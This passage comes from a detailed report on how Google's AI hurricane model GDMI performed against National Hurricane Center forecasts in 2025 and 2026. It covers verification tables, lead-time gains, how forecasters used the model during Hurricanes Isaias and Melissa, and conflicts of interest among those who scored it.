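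| Atlantic: IVCN | 9.6 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Atlantic: HAFS | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific: GDMI | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific: HCCA | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Eastern Pacific: IVCN | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: HAFS | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

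In the Atlantic, GDMI and the official forecast were nearly equal, and both had errors about 3 knots smaller than the consensus models at three days. That is a good result for a model with no fine grid in a season with three Category 5 hurricanes. GDMI did less well in the eastern Pacific. It was the best single model there for the first two days, but at least one version of HAFS beat it from 60 hours onward, by nearly 5 knots at five days. The official forecast and HCCA beat it at every lead time.

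These averages don't show how well the model predicts rapid intensification. NHC's forecasters detected more of these episodes than the real-time models did, but that comparison combines 2023 to 2025, and GDMI made no live forecasts in 2023 or 2024. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes, about 10% of all forecasts, and Cangialosi and colleagues publish no separate score for GDMI on them.

### How many hours the model gained

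The lead-time formula that Alet and colleagues used also works on these tables. GDMI's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles. HCCA's error reached that size just after 60 hours, so GDMI was 12 hours ahead. The table below shows the same calculation for GDMI's two-, three- and four-day errors, with linear interpolation between forecast hours.

| GDMI's track gain, in hours, over | Atlantic, 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
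|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's single forecast | 21 | 23 | 15 | 21 | 38 | 43 |
| TVCN | 20 | 19 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 34 |
| HCCA | 14 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 25 |
| Official forecast | 13 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

In live use, Google's model achieved the claimed gain of about a day over a good single model. At three days in the Atlantic, it gained 23 hours over ECMWF, about 30 over HAFS and about 34 over the GFS. Part of the gain over ECMWF arose because the ECMWF forecast available to forecasters was often older. NHC lists ECMWF's model as running every 12 hours and Google's as running every six.

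In the Atlantic, GDMI's three-day track forecasts gained half a day over HCCA, the best track consensus NHC had there that year, and nine hours over the official forecast. At five days, GDMI was two hours behind the official forecast. Its gains were much larger in the eastern Pacific, where they were close to a full day at three and four days, even over HCCA. An average of the two basins would therefore overstate the gain for Jamaica, which is in the Atlantic basin.

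The intensity results look odder because intensity error grows slowly with lead time, which means a small difference in error can equal many hours. At three days in the Atlantic, GDMI was about 25 hours ahead of HCCA, a difference of only 3 knots, and level with the official forecast. At three days in the eastern Pacific, it was about 12 hours behind HCCA and 14 behind the official forecast.

### Whether the consensus already contained the model

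The evidence indicates that HCCA and TVCN did not include GDMI in 2025. If either had, the comparison above would understate the gain, because GDMI would have been compared partly with itself. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from the Colorado State University institute where Martinez works, describes "ongoing work" in April 2026 to rebuild the plain consensus models and HCCA to include GDMI. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, told AFP that some of the track and intensity consensus aids began including the model in 2026 (published by eNCA as *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

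The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated on 1 June 2026, now lists GDMI as an input to TVCN, IVCN and the consensus for wind radii, but not among HCCA's 11 inputs. TVCN is a plain average of up to six models, so GDMI usually has about a sixth of the weight, and about an eighth in IVCN. Because TVCN now includes GDMI, comparing the two from 2026 onward no longer shows how GDMI performs against the guidance forecasters would have without it.

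NHC began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, according to Brown, so its forecasters had GDMI's forecasts when they made the official forecasts that GDMI beat. The official score therefore already includes whatever benefit they got from GDMI, and the nine-hour Atlantic gain is GDMI's remaining lead.

The tables allow only a rough guess at how much GDMI improved the official forecasts. Over 2023 to 2025 combined, the official Atlantic track forecast was about as skilful as the consensus models. In the 2025 comparison, it led HCCA by about 3 hours and TVCN by about 9 at three days. In the eastern Pacific, it led them by about 7 and 15 hours. If forecasters would otherwise only have matched the consensus, and if GDMI was the whole reason they did better, those leads are what it added. Both assumptions favour the model, since forecasters can beat a consensus by their own judgement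 and also had other new guidance.

The spread is even wider when official forecasts are compared with those from earlier years. At three days, the 2025 forecasts were about 3 hours ahead of the 2020–2024 average in the Atlantic and 23 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. But the eastern Pacific storms were easier to forecast that year, with CLIPER5's three-day error down by 12%, and one unusually good season is weak evidence of what caused the improvement.

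Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that another new AI model, ECMWF's, also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, though it had essentially no skill at intensity. Without Google's model, forecasters could therefore still have had some of GDMI's track advantage over the older consensus models, but not the intensity advantage. ECMWF did not add its correction for weak winds until August 2026.

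### The 2026 season so far

NHC's report on 2025 came out at the end of March 2026, so its final scores for 2026 are probably some months away. Until then, the best figures are the running scores kept by James Franklin, a retired NHC branch chief, and published by Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami station Local 10.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives Franklin's results up to 6 September for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined. GDMI had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model and also beat the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. On the official error curves of 2025, a 30% cut at five days corresponds to a gain of 22 hours in the Atlantic and 24 in the eastern Pacific. The model's long-range track forecasts may therefore have been about a day ahead of the official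 forecast as well by then.

On intensity, GDMI did only about as well as the official forecast. HCCA did best, and if the June list was still correct, it didn't use GDMI. Franklin's figures leave out both ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, so they don't show how GDMI compares with its nearest AI rival.

On 16 October, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported, citing an update by Franklin, that GDMI was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In November, Brown named GDMI and HCCA as two of the best aids for track and intensity. Leading on track two years running is notable because the best model often changes from one season to the next, according to NOAA slides.

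The 2026 season was an uneven test, though. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Pacific was unusually busy, while the Atlantic produced ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias. Because Isaias formed in October, the September scores include no Atlantic hurricanes and provide very little evidence of how the model would handle another storm like Melissa in the Caribbean.

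Franklin also found a case in which the forecast with smaller errors was not the more useful one. Hurricane Lowell brushed the western Hawaiian islands in early September, after its path shifted well to the east in the last three days. GDMI had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the whole storm. But its successive forecasts jumped back and forth while NHC moved its own steadily east, and Franklin judged that the official forecast "homed in" on the right track sooner.

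NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for this steadiness, because an evacuation is hard to run on a forecast that swings every six hours. Cangialosi and colleagues measure steadiness directly at four and five days, and for 2023 to 2025 the official Atlantic forecast was steadier than HCCA, TVCN and the leading single models. They have no such score for GDMI. Average error doesn't measure steadiness, and neither does any lead-time gain calculated from it. A model that is 50 km too far east and then 50 km too far west gets the same average error as one that stays 50 km too far east throughout.

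### Who did the scoring

Many of the people who produced these scores also helped write the *Nature* article announcing the model. Google's author list for the article includes Franklin, as well as Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote NHC's report with two others. It also includes Mark DeMaria, who shares the credit with Franklin for some of the 2025 charts, and Wallace Hogsett, who led the introduction of AI models at NHC and now runs HurriLab, which produced a favourable analysis of Isaias. NHC has an agreement with Google to work on the model's successors.

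This conflict is real, but it has less room to do harm than it might seem. NHC's rules predate the model, since it has used the same intensity baseline since 2006 and its treatment of special forecasts dates from 2005. The authors were also evaluating their own agency's work, and they reported that a company's model had beaten it. The same tables include the results that went against GDMI.

Outsiders can check much of this. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes the error of each official forecast back to 1970, and its list of models marks several as restricted, including ECMWF's, but not GDMI. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, made his own comparison on 31 October 2025, which TechSpot reported. For the 13 Atlantic storms up to then, he found that the five-day error was 165 nautical miles for GDMI and 360 for the GFS. NHC's final figures, on a slightly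 different set of forecasts, were 173 and 362. McNoldy used the same stream of forecasts as NHC, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic and the choice of cases more than the underlying data. Interviewed for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), McNoldy described the model as already one of the best for path and strength by the end of that season.

In November 2025, Local 10 reported, based on Franklin's preliminary scores, that the model led on track and intensity in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. NHC's final tables don't support that for intensity in the eastern Pacific. Franklin may have combined the two oceans. When they are pooled, the final three-day intensity error is 13.8 knots for GDMI and 14.8 for HCCA, even though HCCA had the smaller error in the eastern Pacific.

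An evaluation by the UK Met Office would be only partly independent, because it too has staff among the *Nature* paper's authors. The anonymous *Nature* referee who checked the live forecasts had no such tie on record but published no scores.

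## How forecasters and emergency managers describe using the model

NHC staff have described, in interviews and in their Discussions, what they did when GDMI disagreed with other models. GDMI's season scores don't show this. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, is a second case to compare with Melissa.

### How the model entered NHC's work

Alet and his colleague Tom Andersson gave NHC a first look at the model in March 2025, at its Miami headquarters. *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), an article on Google's blog, reports that the audience included a leading hurricane specialist who had once suggested in a paper that track forecasting might have reached its limits. Andersson recalls the specialist calling the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". Google's earlier weather models had predicted intensity poorly, however, and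 Meares writes that forecasters didn't fully trust them.

Google then gave a group of "trusted testers" access to the forecasts. Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google Research, demonstrated the display to an NHC forecaster. It was a world map of Google's forecasts alongside those from the models NHC already used. The forecaster found it helpful but pointed out that much of the job concerns storms that haven't formed yet. In response, Google added an "expert mode" for the testers that marks possible future cyclones with small circles. Each circle represents a chance of about 2%, or one ensemble member in 50. The public version of the site, Weather Lab, opened on 12 June 2025.

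Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, described the 2025 season as "all about experimentation" in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). He said that NHC and its partners tested the AI tools before using any for operational decisions, and that forecasters began to use them as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

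Hurricane Erin, in August, was the first prominent test. According to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), Franklin found that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days and stayed competitive through day five. It also beat the corrected consensus models, which forecasters had considered the best guidance available. Two months later, NHC was relying on it for Melissa. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting is AI* (2025) reported that the center had cited the model in many of its Discussions by the end of the season. The model was already influencing official forecasts, although NHC still called it experimental.

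In 2026 NHC added GDMI to its plain consensus models, and Google enlarged the ensemble from 50 members to as many as 1,000. Local 10 reported in June that Google and NOAA were testing the larger ensemble in NHC's wind speed probabilities, the published odds that a particular place will have winds of a particular strength. NHC calculates these odds with a Monte Carlo method, which simulates 1,000 storms by varying the forecast at random. The members of Google's ensemble differ in ways that fit the weather of the day, so they might give more realistic odds. If the trial succeeds, better odds could matter more to emergency managers than a better track forecast, because they have to make decisions for particular towns.

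Forecasters also hope that more members will help with rapid intensification. The same Local 10 article includes a chart by DeMaria that scores several models' probabilities of rapid intensification in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. Google's 50-member ensemble was the best two to three days ahead but "struggled" at shorter range. The chart adds some evidence beyond the *Nature* tests, which scored rapid intensification only for the first 24 hours. It suggests that forecasters should trust the model more for an early signal of rapid strengthening than for details on the final day. But the scores are hard to apply to the current system because Google replaced the tracker in September, partway through the season.

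### One six-hour cycle

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 a.m. Central time (09:00 UTC) on Thursday 8 October, shows how forecasters use the model in a single forecast cycle. Philippe Papin, who had also written forecasts for Melissa, wrote it.

Papin first set Isaias's current strength at 70 knots, using readings from two aircraft. Just after the previous regular forecast, an Air Force Reserve aircraft had released a dropsonde that measured winds averaging 76 knots in the lowest 150 metres, so NHC upgraded the storm to a hurricane at 03:30 UTC without waiting for the next scheduled forecast. A NOAA aircraft then took over, and its radar measured winds of up to 80 knots at a height of about 500 metres.

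The GDMI forecast available to Papin would have come from the 00:00 UTC run, shifted in the usual way to match the storm's position at 06:00.

The model is fast, but it can't avoid this six-hour delay because it can't start until ECMWF's analysis is ready. Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist, told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) that most other AI models depend on the same European starting data, and that the next step is to use AI to produce that data too.

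Forecasters can view Google's forecasts on their own workstations. A screenshot in the National Weather Service's interview shows Google's ensemble alongside NOAA's AI ensemble, AI-GEFS, for Tropical Storm Gabrielle in 2025. It comes from an experimental version of AWIPS, the Weather Service's forecasting software. GDMI, the average of Google's ensemble, is easy to compare with other models but can mislead. If half the members take a storm to Louisiana and half to Florida, their average may run through Alabama, where none of them goes. Forecasters have to look at the individual members to see this split.

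To forecast the track, Papin first considered what was steering the storm. High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward while a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, strengthened over the Gulf coast, and together they would turn Isaias northeast and then north. The models agreed on the turn but not on its location, with the physics-based models farther west and the AI models farther east. Papin kept the track close to the previous forecast and leaned towards GDMI and HCCA because they had been "our best performing track guidance this year".

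Papin favoured GDMI because of its record that season. The Discussion gives no physical explanation of why the eastern models should be right, and a forecaster may not have one for a model whose workings are hard to inspect. The intensity forecast relied more on physical reasoning. Wind shear, a change of wind with height that can tilt and weaken a storm, was about 20 knots, but the water was 30°C and Isaias was strengthening anyway. Papin forecast 95 knots within 24 hours, one knot short of a major hurricane. That was near the high end of the guidance and close to both HCCA and GDMI. Papin then forecast some weakening before landfall as the shear rose to 40–50 knots.

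Forecasters' last step was to turn the forecast into warnings about wind, storm surge and rain. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that forecasters use their expertise to translate a hurricane forecast "into the hazard space", which is what the public most needs.

Forecasters use GDMI the same way when little is at stake. In August 2026, as Tropical Storm Iselle decayed in the open Pacific, the National Hurricane Center placed its forecast track between HCCA and the average of Google's ensemble. In another Iselle forecast, the center put the track near the middle of the guidance, closest to the same two models.

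### Independent errors and the black box

In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett calls AI models and the older models "highly complementary" because they use different methods and so make different types of errors.

The benefit depends on how different the errors are. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have the same typical error, σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

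σ_average = σ √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 5% if their correlation is 0.8.

Hogsett describes the AI guidance as "independent", which is a little too strong. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from ECMWF's analysis, so an error in that analysis can affect both its forecast and ECMWF's physics-based one. AI models may also make similar errors, since many learned from the same weather records. For Isaias, the AI forecasts clustered in the east while the physics-based ones clustered in the west. Five AI models in agreement give a forecaster more evidence than one model would, but probably much less than five independent forecasts would.

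Hogsett also sees speed as a benefit. He expects it will soon give forecasters thousands of possible outcomes for each storm. NHC could then explain the risks from wind and water with more confidence.

However, Hogsett says that AI systems are changing quickly and that forecasters constantly have to work out why a model produced a particular result. He thinks it will take a few years and many more storms to judge their strengths and weaknesses more fully. Franklin told Freedman, in CNN's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that the AI models are "kind of a black box". He said Google's was in some ways harder to use than the European model or the GFS, because it isn't tied to physics and could produce almost any answer it finds in past data. McNoldy told Meszaros that not knowing why the model is right "makes us a little uncomfortable".

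This matters most when a forecaster is deciding whether to reject a forecast. If a physics-based model weakens a hurricane because the model overestimates wind shear, the forecaster can compare its winds with aircraft readings and discount the result if the two disagree. Forecasters can partly do the same check with WeatherNext Cyclones, because it also predicts the surrounding weather, including the air currents that steer the storm. Its estimate of maximum wind is harder to check because it comes from a learned pattern.

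### Praise and caution

Lowry's praise is much stronger than Hogsett's. Lowry, who has advised NHC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, told Meszaros that Google's model was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". He also said AI developers were making advances in a year that would once have taken a decade or more. NHC's 2025 scores support his claim about the pace of progress when Google's model is compared with single physics-based models, but not when it is compared with the Atlantic consensus forecasts that NHC already had.

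NHC forecasters told Freedman that the model had helped them reach the "holy grail" of their field, accurate predictions of rapid changes in intensity. In the same article, Cangialosi called AI "an amazing tool" but stressed that it makes mistakes like every other approach and can't give exactly the right answer for a storm's track, strength or impacts. Brennan said after Isaias that Google's model still needed work.

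Both Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative warned Freedman against judging the model by one storm. Hogsett said performance over a whole season mattered more. In the later interview, he said Melissa was the storm that stood out in 2025 because the AI models had settled early on its likely track and intensity, but he added that traditional models had done better in other cases. Google has since given Melissa more prominence, and Google DeepMind's August 2026 announcement cites only that storm as evidence of "real-world impact".

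Hogsett also said that over many storms the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That may be true over several years, but in 2025 GDMI's track forecasts beat the official ones at most lead times.

Hogsett co-authored the *Nature* paper and so had a professional interest in the model's success, which makes his caution more persuasive than his praise. He left NHC and launched the weather company HurriLab in June 2026. After Isaias he told Lowry that "we are seeing a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades".

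### Hurricane Isaias

People on the Gulf coast had little time to prepare for Isaias. NHC issued its first forecast at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday 6 October, and the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, about 76 hours later. A model that makes better five-day forecasts could help with such a storm only if forecasters trusted its predictions before the storm formed.

The models' forecasts diverged early. According to Lowry, the physics-based ensembles favoured a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros reported that Google's model showed the storm heading for the western Panhandle "right out of the gate".

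The first official forecast left both possibilities open. *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* (Klos, 2026) reported that the National Hurricane Center expected a Category 2 landfall somewhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach. The center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) listed no watches in effect but told people along the northern Gulf coast to monitor the storm, which was forecast to approach on Friday. By early Wednesday, the official track took the storm to the Mobile, Alabama, area by Saturday, according to *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), from the storm-tracking site Atmostorm.

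The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued the first watches at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 7 October, when Isaias still had winds of only 45 mph. *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) put the coast from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, under a hurricane watch, and a longer stretch, from the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, Florida, under a storm surge watch. NHC expected tropical-storm conditions to begin around midday on Friday, about 50 hours later, so the lead time was close to its usual 48 hours.

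EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) summarised the reasoning NHC gave that morning. NHC had moved its track east, but the track was still west of both GDMI and HCCA. NHC issued the watches because the forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance showed a stronger, faster storm.

This is the best evidence from Isaias that AI guidance may have affected the timing of an official alert. NHC usually issues a watch a fixed time before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, so the timing depends on the forecast. Lowry reports that the physics-based European and American ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. If forecasters had relied on them, they might have issued the first watch on Thursday instead of Wednesday, giving the coast a day less warning.

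The evidence supports, at most, that Google's model was one of several reasons not to wait, so it shouldn't get credit for the whole extra day. Other AI models also predicted a faster storm than the physics-based ones did, and HCCA, which probably didn't use GDMI, was also east of the official track. NHC had expected the storm to approach on Friday since its first advisory.

At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, NHC expected landfall late on Friday or early on Saturday, Lucey told viewers in Mississippi (*Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east*, 2026). An hour later, a seven-day local state of emergency took effect in Okaloosa County, which includes Destin (Crestview News Bulletin, *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias*, 2026). That was seven hours after the first hurricane watch and about 51 hours before landfall. NHC was issuing warnings by 10 p.m. and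 still giving extra weight to GDMI and HCCA, EconoTimes reported.

Papin's forecast at 4 a.m. on Thursday included a hurricane warning from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay–Gulf county line in Florida. A straight line between its forecast positions crosses the coast near the Alabama–Florida border at about 9:30 p.m. on Friday. Isaias made landfall at about 8:30 p.m., roughly 100 km farther east, with winds of 105 mph. The timing was off by only about an hour, and the location error was fairly ordinary, since official Atlantic forecasts for 36 to 48 hours ahead missed by an average of 78 to 91 km in 2025.

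Destin was inside the hurricane watch and the later warning, so moving the forecast 100 km east wouldn't have given the town an earlier alert. It might have changed where officials expected the worst flooding. According to the Wednesday advisory, the deepest water comes near the landfall point and to the east of it. A storm that hits the Alabama border therefore threatens Pensacola with high water, but landfall at Destin would move the greatest danger towards Panama City. That day NHC forecast a possible surge of 5 to 7 feet for Mobile Bay and the whole coast from Ocean Springs to Indian Pass. With more confidence in an eastern track, officials in Alabama might have been able to evacuate fewer people.

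The Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County prepares for Hurricane Isaias* (2026) describes officials making final preparations at the county's emergency operations center in Niceville. On Friday 9 October, the day of landfall, WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026) reported evacuations and open shelters across the region and said officials were urging residents to finish preparing.

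HurriLab's preliminary analysis, which Lowry published a week after landfall, ranked Google's model first for track. The analysis used the fair energy score, which is related to the CRPS but works for positions on a map and doesn't favor ensembles with more members. The European and American AI ensembles came next. The physics-based ensembles were far behind, with track errors more than double their five-year average. Google's model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the actual landfall location.

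Hogsett founded HurriLab, so this assessment is not independent, but Brennan also told Meszaros that the model had forecast track more accurately than the other models. Brennan said its intensity forecasts were less accurate than NHC's own blended forecast. Passing on Google's output alone would therefore have given the coast a worse estimate of the wind.

### Emergency managers and other weather services

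It is unknown whether any emergency manager changed a decision about Isaias because of Google's model. Okaloosa County's declaration fits the timing of NHC's watch, and the county could have issued it at the same hour even if nobody there had heard of the model. Meszaros's article on the model's success quotes forecasters and researchers but no emergency manager. That is weak evidence that no emergency manager used the model, since officials don't always say publicly which forecast persuaded them to act.

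Most claims about evacuation, including WGCU's, are about what could happen. Kate Musgrave of CIRA, another co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Michigan Public that growing coastal populations need more and more time to evacuate, and that AI should allow earlier forecasts. Neither she nor WGCU gave an example of an evacuation that had started sooner.

Weather Lab is public, so emergency managers can look at the model without waiting for NHC. Since August 2026 the site has also shown global forecasts of temperature, rain and wind. A county official in Destin could have opened it on Tuesday and found a forecast more accurate than the official one. But an official who used the site for every storm would have to deal with the model's sudden shifts.

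Lowry (2026) explains in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that NHC's forecasters wait to see whether a shift is a real trend before making a large change. During Hurricane Lowell, an official relying on Weather Lab alone would have had to judge that without the forecasters.

Broadcasters have used the site. Lowry illustrated that article with a Weather Lab map of Lowell and a second storm, Norbert. The map showed 64 forecasts from the experimental WeatherNext 3. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* presents GDMI as a new tool for forecasters. These outlets can influence how the public prepares, but they don't issue official warnings or order evacuations.

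Other national weather services' use of the model is much less well documented than that of NHC, whose forecasters name GDMI in public Discussions and explain how far they followed it. Google DeepMind names the UK Met Office and "weather agencies around the world" as collaborators, but an agency can help to develop or test a model without using it in its own forecasts. The open release in August 2026 made wider use possible, but it doesn't show which services have adopted the model.

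Many planners get the model's help only through those official forecasts, including planners in US counties that follow NHC's advisories and in countries, such as Jamaica, that rely on NHC as their regional centre. They receive a single official track and aren't told how much of it came from Google. On the Thursday before Isaias struck, that track was Papin's compromise between GDMI, HCCA and the forecast from six hours earlier.

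## The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, advisory by advisory

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued 29 regular forecasts before Melissa reached Jamaica, one every six hours for a week. Its *Hurricane MELISSA Advisory Archive* (2025) lists them all. Members of the weather forum Storm2K copied the full texts into a thread as they came out. The user kevin started the thread on 21 October (*NATL*, 2025), and cycloneye posted most of what followed (*NATL*, 2025).

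The table shows times before landfall, which was at 17:25 UTC on Tuesday 28 October, according to NHC's final report as cited by The Watchers (2026). Winds are in knots, and Category 5 starts at 137. Jamaica is five hours behind UTC, so a forecast issued at 21:00 UTC came out at 4 p.m. there.

| Issued (UTC) | Hours to landfall | Melissa's winds | Highest wind in the official forecast | Google's 50-member ensemble | Alert for Jamaica |
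|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 15:00 | 170 | 45 | 70 | Most members keep the storm in the Caribbean | Tropical storm watch |
| 22 Oct, 21:00 | 140 | 45 | 115 | Average weaker than the official forecast | Tropical storm watch |
| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 116 | 40 | 125 | All 50 reach Category 3 or higher | Hurricane watch, tropical storm warning |
| 24 Oct, 15:00 | 98 | 40 | 130 | All 50 reach Category 4 or higher | Hurricane watch, tropical storm warning |
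| 24 Oct, 21:00 | 92 | 55 | 135 | Most reach Category 5 | Hurricane watch, tropical storm warning |
| 25 Oct, 03:00 | 86 | 55 | 135 | No count given | Hurricane warning |
| 25 Oct, 15:00 | 74 | 60 | 135 | About 40 reach Category 5 | Hurricane warning |
| 25 Oct, 21:00 | 68 | 80 | 140 | About 40 reach Category 5 | Hurricane warning |
| 26 Oct, 21:00 | 44 | 125 | 140 | 48 reach Category 5 | Hurricane warning |
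| 27 Oct, 03:00 | 38 | 125 | 140, at the coast | No count given | Hurricane warning |

### 21 and 22 October: a weak storm and divided models

In their first forecast, NHC's forecasters expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid". They predicted winds of 70 knots at 12:00 UTC on 26 October, but by that hour Melissa had winds of 120 knots and was about 100 nautical miles from the forecast position. The forecasters already had Google's ensemble, and had drawn their track between its average (GDMI) and the corrected consensus (HCCA).

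Jamaica issued a tropical storm watch at the same time, a week before landfall, because NHC expected Melissa to pass near the island by Thursday 23 October.

The track was hard to predict because it depended on the storm's structure. Wind shear was tilting Melissa, so its circulation higher up lay east of its surface centre. If the storm became upright, winds high in the atmosphere would steer it northeast towards Haiti. If it stayed tilted and shallow, it would stall and then drift west, south of Jamaica. The GFS predicted the northeast turn, but by the first night NHC was calling that forecast an outlier.

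On the morning of 22 October the track from Google's model, GDMI, moved northeast, in the same direction as the GFS. Many of the model's ensemble members brought Melissa ashore on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. ECMWF's model kept the storm farther west. Papin mostly followed ECMWF but, "out of respect" for GDMI, set NHC's official track slightly east of the ECMWF ensemble average, which turned out to be the wrong direction.

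That afternoon Papin forecast rapid intensification, defined as a rise of at least 30 knots in a day. The official forecast had winds increasing by exactly that much, from 70 knots at 72 hours to 100 knots at 96 hours, and reaching 115 knots, Category 4, at 120 hours. Lowry (2025) reported in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*, citing figures from the meteorologist Tomer Burg, that this was the first time NHC had explicitly forecast rapid intensification three to four days ahead.

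Google's model contributed little to this forecast. Papin wrote that the official forecast agreed best with HCCA and was lower than the latest runs of three regional hurricane models, including both versions of HAFS. The next morning, Lowry wrote that the official forecast was stronger than both GDMI and HCCA, while HAFS showed Melissa at or near Category 5. Lowry may have been comparing slightly later model runs, which would explain why the two accounts place HCCA differently. In both accounts, it was the physics-based regional models that pushed the forecast towards a stronger storm.

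The five-day forecast put Melissa less than 30 nautical miles from its reported location on the afternoon of 27 October, but underestimated its wind speed by about 30 knots.

### 23 October: 50 members out of 50

At 12:00 UTC on Thursday 23 October, 125 hours before landfall, Jamaica issued a hurricane watch and raised its tropical storm watch to a warning. That was very early by NHC's usual 48-hour timetable, but Melissa was only 345 km from Kingston, and NHC thought strong winds could reach the island on Friday. The storm then barely moved, so the winds came later than NHC had expected.

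The models still forecast different tracks for Melissa near Jamaica. That morning ECMWF's model showed the storm passing south of the island, GDMI showed it crossing the island, and HMON, one of the US regional models, showed it passing to the north.

Six hours later, Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that GDMI had "abruptly shifted" from the northeastern side of the models to the southwestern side, close to ECMWF. Both versions of HAFS had moved the opposite way. Papin moved the official track slightly south, using a blend of HCCA and GDMI.

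The ensemble members agreed much more on intensity than on track. All 50 forecast that Melissa would become a major hurricane, at a time when its winds were 40 knots and its structure had just deteriorated again. This agreement was useful because the track was so uncertain, and the model forecast a dangerous storm whichever path Melissa took. Papin raised the official peak intensity forecast to 125 knots, which was closest to GDMI's forecast, though some regional models forecast an even stronger storm.

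The same forecast put Melissa near Jamaica's western tip at 18:00 UTC on 28 October, about half an hour after landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* presents it as five days' notice of a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. The forecast was bold, but its wind speed was still 35 knots below the 160 knots at landfall.

By that night the models had split into clearer groups. The GFS and HAFS tracks passed east of Jamaica, according to the National Hurricane Center (NHC). The tracks from ECMWF, the Canadian and British models, HCCA and GDMI passed south of the island and then turned north near or beyond its western end. The NHC kept its forecast with the western group.

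### 24 October: 11 nautical miles

At 15:00 UTC on Friday, every member of Google's ensemble forecast that Melissa would reach at least Category 4. Papin wrote that the main uncertainty was when rapid intensification would begin. The official forecast peaked at 130 knots, and its track was again roughly a blend of HCCA and GDMI.

NHC later singled out this forecast for its accuracy. The *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) put its error four days ahead at about 11 nautical miles. The average official four-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 114 nautical miles.

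Some of that precision was luck, as the next few forecasts show. In *Hurricane Melissa*, ECMWF's review of the storm, Magnusson and Prates judged forecasts by where and when the storm would cross latitude 18°N, which runs along Jamaica's south coast. The table applies the same measure to NHC's forecasts, with straight-line interpolation between forecast positions. Kingston is at about 76.8°W and the island's western tip at about 78.4°W.

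| Official forecast issued (UTC) | Crosses 18°N (28 Oct, UTC) | At longitude |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 18:00 | 78.4°W |
| 24 Oct, 15:00 | 16:00 | 78.0°W |
| 24 Oct, 21:00 | 19:00 | 77.3°W |
| 25 Oct, 09:00 | 08:00 | 77.1°W |
| 25 Oct, 21:00 | 10:00 | 77.2°W |
| 26 Oct, 15:00 | 14:00 | 77.5°W |
| 27 Oct, 03:00 | 12:00 | 77.8°W |

Friday morning's forecast put landfall in the southwest of the island, where Melissa did come ashore, and was only about an hour and a half early. Over the next day the official track moved east towards Kingston and the expected landfall moved forward by up to eight hours. The track didn't return most of the way west until Sunday night. ECMWF's ensembles had the same fault. Magnusson and Prates found that around 25 October both its physics-based and its AI ensemble still turned the storm north too early, which showed eastern Jamaica under threat.

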